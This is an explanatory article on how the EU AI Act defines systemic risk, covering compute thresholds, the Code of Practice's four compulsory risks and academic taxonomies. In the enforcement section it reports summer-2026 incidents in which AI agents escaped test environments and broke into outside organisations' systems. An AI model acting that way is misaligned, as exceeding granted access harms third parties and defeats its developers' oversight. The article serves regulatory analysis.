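# "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act and taxonomies of systemic risk from general-purpose AI

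## What does the AI Act mean by systemic risk, and which models does it cover?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and grades them by the risk of their use. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models (OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini, Mistral's models) that other firms build into their own products. It regulates these models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains. The chapter's heaviest duties fall on the providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

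The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it roughly means the danger that one failure spreads until a whole system breaks down. EU lawmakers wrote their own definition for AI in Article 3(65) and a separate test in Article 51 for deciding which models to classify as having systemic risk. The definition and the test do not match well, and most disputes about the law's scope start from that mismatch.

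Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. Because this definition gives developers nothing to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

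Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and most must also supply technical documentation. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

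### The definition

A risk has to meet three conditions to count as systemic under Article 3(65).

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The condition therefore depends on how a model compares with others and sets no absolute level of skill or danger.

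The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people and firms use them, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's provider through the firms that build on the model to the people who use their products. If a bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking software and a thousand phone apps all run on one model, a flaw in that model can appear in all of them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls this "vertical" diffusion and contrasts it with the "horizontal" spread among users addressed by the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on very large platforms and search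 engines.

For examples one has to go to recital 110. (Recitals are the explanatory passages that precede a law's articles. They guide interpretation and impose no duties.) It begins with broad groups of effects: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to public health, to democratic processes or to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A longer list follows, which lawmakers drew from "international approaches" to AI:

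- deliberate misuse, and unintended loss of control over models that depart from human intent
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that use tools, control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
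- the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects", up to the scale of a whole city, field of activity or community

The chain-reaction clause describes how harm spreads, whereas most of the other entries name a harm or a dangerous ability. It comes closest to what an economist would recognise as systemic, but it appears at the end of a list in a recital. The closest wording in Article 3(65) is the phrase about the value chain, which a simple flaw copied into many products would satisfy without any chain reaction.

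### How a model enters the category

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as a model with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Direct assessment of capabilities is the least developed part of the scheme. The Commission is supposed to specify the tools for this assessment in delegated acts, which are secondary laws it adopts under powers in the Act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission still treated these acts as a future step. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission had moved systemic-risk criteria down its list of priorities for the year.

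Article 51(2) therefore sets a numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The reason, given in Recital 111, is that training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The threshold is also practical because a company has to reserve its chips before a large training run, so it can know in advance whether the run will exceed the threshold.

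Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 15 trillion training tokens (the word fragments that a model learns from). For dense language models of the usual transformer design, the European Commission accepts this approximation, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

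The factor of 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The result is 3.6 times the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent either way, which gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, all of it above the threshold. The run would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, little more than a quarter of the way through.

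A provider may instead calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. One of the Commission's examples assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half of that. On those figures, the hypothetical run would occupy 10,000 chips for about 84 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used a similar amount of compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

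Providers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model can thus acquire much of a frontier model's skill while most of the compute behind that skill is left out of its total. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a publication of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed.

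The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model should estimate its training compute before the main training run starts. Because the estimate exceeds the threshold, Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The hypothetical provider would have a decent case, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, a model from early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, almost thirteen times as much. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and lapse only if it agrees.

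The Commission does not accept that safeguards, existing or planned, take a model out of the systemic-risk category, because in its view the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. Hacker and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. They read high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for the label, since otherwise a frontier model with near-perfect guardrails would count as systemically risky even if it posed no such risk. On the Commission's view, a provider that admits its model has frontier capabilities would have to contest the classification using some feature of the model other than its safeguards, and it is hard to think of one that would work.

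The remaining route is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. They also cover the model's types of input and output (such as biological sequences), its benchmark results, its autonomy and tools, its number of end-users, and its reach among businesses. Under the last criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

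Designation is the only way a model with modest capabilities but very wide use might enter the category. Even then, the Act is inconsistent about whether wide use is enough. Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to capability, but the same sentence attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

### What "specific to" and "Union market" could mean

Much depends on two phrases in the definition, and Hacker and colleagues work through the possible readings of each.

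If "specific to" high-impact capabilities is read as applying to whole categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, a category would qualify only if it arose solely with the most advanced models. Almost no category would qualify, because older models can already help with a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign.

It could instead refer to the level of a risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. On this reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if that combination is significantly higher for them than for other models, even if weaker models carry some of the risk. For example, an old model may give an attacker a little help with biological weapons, but the risk would still be specific to frontier models if they give much more.

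The broadest reading would require only that the most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if other models have it too. Writing text is such a capability, so fabricated facts and large-scale discrimination would easily count as systemic risks.

The three authors would prefer the generous reading, but they conclude that the reading by level prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. The generous reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51, whose benchmarks and compute threshold make sense only if lawmakers had advanced abilities in mind. The authors add that the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 for meeting these duties, both assume the reading by level. This last point is weaker because neither document binds a court, but the argument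 from Article 51 is probably enough without it.

Awkwardly, the reading by level excludes from the legal definition of systemic risk any risk that is about equally grave in old and new models, however much damage it does. Bias and discrimination, which recital 110 names, may well be excluded this way.

"Union market" raises a similar problem. Read narrowly, it means commerce. That reading has some basis, because the Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market, and because it grew out of product-safety law. But under that reading, discrimination against a minority or the gradual decline of public debate would count only to the extent that it had economic effects.

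Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so a serious harm to those rights is a harm to the market. Article 3(65) gives this reading some support because it refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights. They concede that this wording does not settle the matter, because the definition still requires proof of an impact on the market. The Digital Services Act offers stronger support. It has the same treaty basis, Article 114, but does not require a market impact, so Article 114 did not force lawmakers to include that requirement in the AI Act.

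### A moving definition and a fixed threshold

Because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by the most advanced models, the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a more capable one. The European Commission accepts this and does not tie the term to a fixed level of capability. Hacker and colleagues call the result a "moving target problem". A model that was at the frontier two years ago can fall outside the definition even though its abilities, users and potential for harm have not changed. If progress stalls and many models have similar capabilities at the top, it becomes unclear which are the "most advanced". In practice, an ageing model may stay in the category longer than the definition implies, because the Commission compares it with rival models as they stood at the time of notification.

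The compute threshold has the opposite defect, because it is fixed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) counted one model on the EU market in July 2024 with an officially reported figure above 10^25 FLOP, plus a handful of likely others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above the threshold by April 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 and cannot rule out another 22. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the true figure for late 2026 must be higher, probably much higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) said that tens of models would pass the threshold within months.

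Kumar and Manning also estimated how many models would exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They projected total training compute forward and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above the threshold, with a median of 165. They then tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with hardly any growth. This moving threshold is much closer to the definition in Article 3(64), but the Act uses the fixed one. Not all of the 165 models would fall under the Act, since some will never be on sale in the EU. However, the data set covers only notable models, so the projection leaves others out.

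The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without going through the full legislative process again. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the official text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in November 2026.

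### How many providers should the law cover?

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They chose this scope because they take the core of the legal definition to be risk specific to frontier capabilities. They warn that the threshold may soon cover far more than frontier models, with estimates of "hundreds" of models within a few years. They propose a new threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, criteria other than compute, and a public commitment from the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

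Unlike the forecasts, which count models, the chairs count providers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from a dozen developers, so in mid-2025 the threshold still covered roughly as many providers as the chairs wanted. They worry about what will happen when many more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

Hacker and colleagues object that older and smaller models can also do systemic harm. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls, and ageing AI in banks that fails repeatedly. A threshold based on compute can miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and cover a very large one that hardly anyone relies on.

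They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to restrict the heavy duties to a few companies, such as sparing small firms, giving everyone a clear rule or focusing enforcement staff on the most likely sources of trouble. But they object to the Act writing this restriction into its definition of systemic risk. They would define systemic risk by the scale and spread of the harm, and separately use compute, benchmark results, release date or company size to set which models carry the duties.

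The two positions are more compatible than they look. The Commission could limit the duties to 15 providers under either definition, and the chairs' case for a narrow scope does not depend on the claim that only frontier models pose systemic risks. But the Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, whereas changing the definition in Article 3(65) would require new legislation. Under the present wording, leaving a model out of the category also implies that its harms are not systemic, when the real reason may be that its provider is small.

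A dangerous model can fall outside the Act's systemic-risk duties for reasons other than compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model that could ease several steps towards a biological weapon, escapes the duties because the Commission's guidelines tie generality to human language. The paper adds that the smallest version, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, is also below the compute threshold. It calls on the Commission to read "generality" more broadly, revise its guidelines and designate the model under Annex XIII.

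## Which risks must companies assess under the Code of Practice?

The systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce are listed in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, not in the articles of the AI Act. A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused.

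Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, above all where a model makes weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
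- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers

A signatory cannot exempt itself from assessing these four risks, but the Code lets it assess smaller risks in less depth. For example, a model with weak coding skills may need little more than a few quick tests for cyber offence.

Any other risk gets in only if the provider itself concludes, after a set procedure, that its model poses it.

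### The open route

The provider first lists the risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types to work from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The provider must also take account of incidents and near misses with its own and similar models, and of relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

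Next comes the nature of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 treats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as essential characteristics: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the Union market, and spread across the value chain. Six more characteristics are "contributing":

- capability-dependent: the risk grows with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier
- reach-dependent: it grows with the model's reach
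- high velocity: it can materialise faster than anyone can respond
- compounding or cascading: it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions
- difficult or impossible to reverse
- asymmetric impact: a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm

Cascading failure is central to the meaning of "systemic risk" in finance, but in the Code it is only a contributing characteristic. A risk can qualify without involving a chain reaction, and one that does involve a chain reaction must still be specific to frontier capabilities. The Code does not state how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, or whether it needs any.

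The provider also traces each risk to its sources. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources: 14 capabilities (such as automating AI research), 10 propensities (such as discriminatory bias) and 13 features of the model and its setting (such as the number of business users). A source is a factor that helps cause a harm, not the harm itself, so the appendix can include discriminatory bias even though discrimination is not one of the four specified risks.

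### Concentration of power as a test case

Concentration of power shows how much discretion this leaves a provider. The final Code names it as an example in Appendix 1.1 but does not define it. None of the three earlier drafts listed it as a risk.

In an economic version of this risk, thousands of European firms come to depend on one provider's model, and the provider can dictate terms to them. In a political version, a small group uses a very capable model to do work that once needed many officials, analysts or soldiers, any of whom could have refused.

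Both versions plausibly belong on the initial list, though "draw upon" is loose enough that a provider might consult the examples and still leave one off. The essential characteristics are harder to meet. Economic dependence clearly affects the Union market and spreads down the value chain, but the provider can reply that it comes from market share, capital and access to chips. A slightly older model with the same customers would create the same dependence, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

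The political version has the opposite problem. It probably does need frontier capabilities, since a weak model cannot replace a ministry's staff, but one abuse by one group of users does not obviously spread across the value chain. Its effect on the "market" also depends on how broadly one reads that word. Both versions would be hard to reverse and would let a few actors affect many people, but these are only contributing characteristics. On the natural reading of "essential", they cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic.

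A provider that drops the risk at this stage must still describe its identification process in the Model Report it gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.3 requires a justification for the risks the provider identified, but not for each risk it rejected. The provider also has an obvious conflict of interest, because in the economic version of the risk the power would be its own. The AI Office can respond by sending information that the provider must take into account, but nothing in Measure 2.1 obliges the provider to change its conclusion.

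### What happens to a risk that stays in

For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for cyber offence might be a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in hospital software.

The provider then gathers evidence from tests of the model and from sources that do not depend on the particular model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe.

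Risk modelling connects the scenario to the evidence by setting out how the model could lead to harm. The provider uses this to estimate the harm's probability and severity. The Code accepts estimates expressed as a single word ("moderate"), a matrix ("unlikely" by "high impact") or a percentage range for probability combined with a range of damage in euros. For example, a 1 to 2 per cent chance of €10 billion to €50 billion in damage implies an expected loss of €100 million to €1 billion. The AI Office will struggle to compare companies' estimates when the formats differ this much.

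Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its Safety and Security Framework, the company's standing policy on these risks. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a sample tier for cyber offence, which a model would reach if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at about the cost of human experts or less.

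For any other risk, the provider may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The drafters added this exception in March 2025, after commenters objected that tiers may not fit every risk. The exception seems right for privacy or concentration of power, where no single skill shows that a model has become dangerous. But it also lets providers apply the least strict criteria to risks they add on their own judgement.

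The provider must leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If a risk is still unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### From six compulsory risks to four

The first draft, from November 2024, had six compulsory risks.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
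| CBRN | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Cyber offence | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Manipulation | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Loss of control | compulsory | compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | compulsory | compulsory |
| Automated AI research | compulsory | part of loss of human oversight | part of loss of control | part of loss of control |
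| Large-scale discrimination | compulsory | compulsory | example for the open route | example for the open route |

Only one of the six risks really left the list. Automated AI research lost its own heading in December 2024, when the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved it under loss of human oversight, but it survives in the final definition of loss of control, which covers models that autonomously create or improve other models. The move narrowed the concern, which in November was that automated research could speed up AI development in general. The final text treats it as a way for people to lose control.

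In December 2024, the drafters gave two examples of discrimination: models that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, and downstream applications that inherit a model's illegal discriminatory patterns. In March 2025, they moved non-discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". They said they wanted the compulsory list to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also said the risks they left out were serious, but better dealt with under the Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data-protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

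Risks closer to the economist's sense of "systemic" became less prominent over the same months. In December, signatories also had to consider a secondary list, including single points of failure created when a whole system relies on a few models. The March draft replaced that entry with the stability of the financial system, and the final text mentions only "economic security". Cascading harm was also downgraded. The March draft put it in the same undivided list as specificity to advanced capabilities, but the final version ranks it as "contributing".

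### Did the drafters sideline fundamental rights?

Civil-society groups had wanted a broader entry on discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to delete the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It argued that "large-scale" could make discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, and that "illegal" was too narrow because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to this technology.

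The March draft did the opposite and drew sharp protests. CAIDP, a digital-policy group that took part in the drafting, objected that the draft downgraded fundamental rights to "optional". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* calls the range of optional risks "shockingly broad". In BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), consumer groups conceded that the Act limits what the Code can do but thought it left ample room for stronger consumer protection. Not every critic wanted a longer list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from the model-sharing platform, describes two of the draft's categories as among "the most problematic".

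CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the fullest legal argument. It argues that the most advanced models amplify old risks through the scale of their use as well as through new abilities. It adds that the harms to rights named in recital 110 come from international approaches, so the Code's narrow treatment of rights makes it a global outlier.

The drafters' appeal to other laws is weak for the case they described in December, in which a discriminatory pattern passes from one model into many products. Those laws mostly bind the firms that build or use the products, and each firm sees only its own products. The drafters' appeal to the definition of systemic risk is much stronger. Even Hacker and colleagues, who would prefer a generous reading, accept that Article 3(65) excludes risks that are no more serious in new models than in old ones. A recital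 cannot override an article, so the drafters had less freedom than their critics assumed.

The final text also restores some of what the March draft removed. Under that draft, signatories had to add further risks only where they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose them. Now they must compile a list from all five types of risk and draw on the examples. The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 now include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", so companies may no longer ignore fundamental rights. But each company decides for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk to those rights, and it can make a reasonable argument from the essential characteristics that there is none.

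### What companies covered in 2025

Companies' published policies give little sign that they have used the open route. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight companies with Measure 2.1 and listed frameworks for five of them. None of the five set a threshold for discrimination, privacy or concentration of power, and most did not cover all four of the Code's risks. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Meta covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI covered malicious use and loss of control. Only Google DeepMind had a threshold for harmful manipulation.

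This is weak evidence about compliance because the versions from OpenAI and Anthropic predate the final Code, and signatories must show the AI Office their full Framework but need to publish at most a summary. It is better evidence of where the four risks came from. In December 2024, the drafters said they had considered "established practice" when compiling their list, meaning that someone had already shown how to assess at least part of the risk. Assessment was therefore more likely to become compulsory for risks that AI companies already tested for.

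### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

Its first known steps concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. In both, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) left their developers' test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. These incidents fall under the Code's categories of cyber offence and loss of control, so they will not test the open route.

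By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. It did so because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

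Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Although the agents did reach the real world, their escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data.

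Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easiest to make for a model the provider has also placed on the EU market. For a model that never leaves the laboratory, the Commission could not simply rely on the Code. The Code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

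## What do researchers' lists of systemic risks from general-purpose AI contain?

The main academic list of systemic risks from AI, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024), appeared in November 2024, the same month as the Code's first draft. It sorts academic writers' descriptions of these risks into 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. Uuk and colleagues wanted regulators and providers to use it, because the AI Act envisages such a taxonomy but does not supply one.

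The authors adopt the definition in Article 3(65) and note that finance uses the term differently. But their working version, "large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies", is much looser. It keeps the scale of the harm but drops the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code's drafters relied on that requirement when they took discrimination off the compulsory list, so, unsurprisingly, discrimination has its own category in their taxonomy.

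### How the team searched

The team searched Web of Science, Scopus and the legal database MyHein. In May 2024 they tested two search strategies. One searched for AI together with words such as "systemic", "catastrophic" or "societal" and the words "risk" or "harm", which did not have to be adjacent. The other required fixed phrases, such as "systemic risk", "existential harm" or "societal impact". Three reviewers read the titles of up to 200 of the newest results from each database. With fixed phrases, 143 of 576 results looked relevant (24.8 per cent), compared with 64 of 478 (13.4 per cent) with separate words, so the team kept the fixed phrases.

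The full search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, settled their disagreements by discussion and kept 112. A closer check reduced these to 86. Most of the 26 rejected documents did not discuss risks, but two of the rejections are unfortunate because the documents probably had useful material on failures that spread. The team excluded a paper on "multiparty dynamics and failure modes" in AI for not discussing risks, although its title suggests that it does, and a document on the International Monetary Fund's view of generative AI in finance because it was not academic.

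What the team found depended largely on its search phrases. Only four of the 86 titles contain the words "systemic risk", while 19 refer to existential or catastrophic risk. One title concerns the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. No title mentions general-purpose AI, and 52 of the documents date from 2022 or earlier. The research question covered AI in general, so including these documents was not a mistake, but the paper's title describes a narrower subject than its evidence covers. A provider therefore cannot assume that a listed category applies to its model.

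### Thirteen risks and fifty sources

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acting against human interests, including rogue AI |
| Democracy | erosion of democratic processes and trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | large-scale bias and inequality |
| Economy | job losses, wealth inequality, financial instability, labour exploitation |
| Environment | climate change and pollution |
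| Fundamental rights | large-scale violation of rights and freedoms |
| Governance | failures of regulation and oversight |
| Harms to non-humans | harm to animals, and AI capable of suffering |
| Information | large-scale influence on communication and knowledge |
| Irreversible change | lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships |
| Power | concentration of military, economic or political power |
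| Security | cyber warfare, arms races, geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI amplifying the effects or failures of CBRN weapons |

The authors use "source" in the same sense as the Code. They list the 50 sources alphabetically, but these fall into five rough kinds:

- what models can do: persuade people, automate jobs, modify pathogens, carry out surveillance, trade on markets
- what is wrong with models: biased training data, opacity, false output, goals that depart from human intentions
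- how people and companies behave: development races, winner-take-all competition, advertising-driven business, too much trust in automated advice
- why nobody stops the harm: unclear responsibility, slow regulation, damage that is hard to notice or measure
- how AI connects organisations: algorithmic monoculture, centralised platforms, dependency on providers, interconnected networks

Some entries nearly duplicate each other. "Ability to persuade" and "widespread use of persuasion tools" are listed as separate sources of risk, as are the ability to automate jobs and the capabilities that let AI replace humans.

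The researchers document what the literature contains and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, so a risk's inclusion is not evidence that it is real. They built the categories from a rapid review of the 86 documents, many of which were not peer reviewed but were included to capture a wider range of views. They also warn that they chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured reading and that screening involved subjective judgement.

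They promised a second version with more thorough coding, but none had appeared by December 2026. Uuk calls the categories and sources "early findings" in the talk announcement *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Researchers still use them. For example, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) includes them in its comparison of AI risk taxonomies.

### Does the taxonomy hold together?

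Several categories overlap. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so a biased hiring model belongs under both discrimination and fundamental rights, and in a third category if it widens wealth inequality. A nuclear arms race could come under either security or warfare. A company that scored its model category by category would count some harms twice.

Other categories do not name a harm. "Governance" covers regulators' failure to keep up with AI, which explains why harms go unchecked but is not obviously a harm itself. "Irreversible change" mostly describes how long a harm lasts. The Code treats irreversibility as a characteristic that any risk might have, which seems a better way to classify it.

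Uuk and colleagues list all the items that most resemble a system failing as sources of risk. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same few models and can fail together. Interconnected networks can pass a fault from one part to another, and dependency on a provider leaves its customers without alternatives. Calling these sources seems reasonable, because a monoculture harms nobody until the shared model goes wrong. But the list has no category for the breakdown that follows, though one would expect it to. The closest is a phrase about financial instability under "economy".

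The paper concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source and are "usually not one-off incidents". It describes them as building up gradually, more like climate change than like an accident. That fits job losses, environmental damage and declining trust quite well, but not a nuclear exchange or a rogue AI, which are also on its list. If risks accumulate from many sources, it is important to know which sources contribute to which risks, but the taxonomy puts risks and sources in two separate alphabetical lists and does not connect them.

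*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into "decisive" and "accumulative" ones, and classes mass unemployment, concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative.

### "Systemic" as distinct from misuse and malfunction

Other researchers reserve the word "systemic" for a much smaller set of risks. Maham and Küspert's policy brief *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023) sorts nine risks into three groups. Uuk and colleagues consulted the brief, among other works, when choosing search terms.

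One list divides the risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Unreliability covers discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and accidents. Misuse covers cybercrime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated abuse. Systemic risks arise because a few companies develop the models and society adopts them very quickly. Economic power becomes concentrated in those companies, their models spread a narrow set of values, and schools, labour markets and public debate cannot adapt in time. These harms can occur even if nobody misuses a model and every model works as intended.

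The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division. It is a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines systemic risks as those that "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy" and discusses only two, the effects on labour markets and on human autonomy.

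The evidence they cite for both shows gradual change. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, but others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it.

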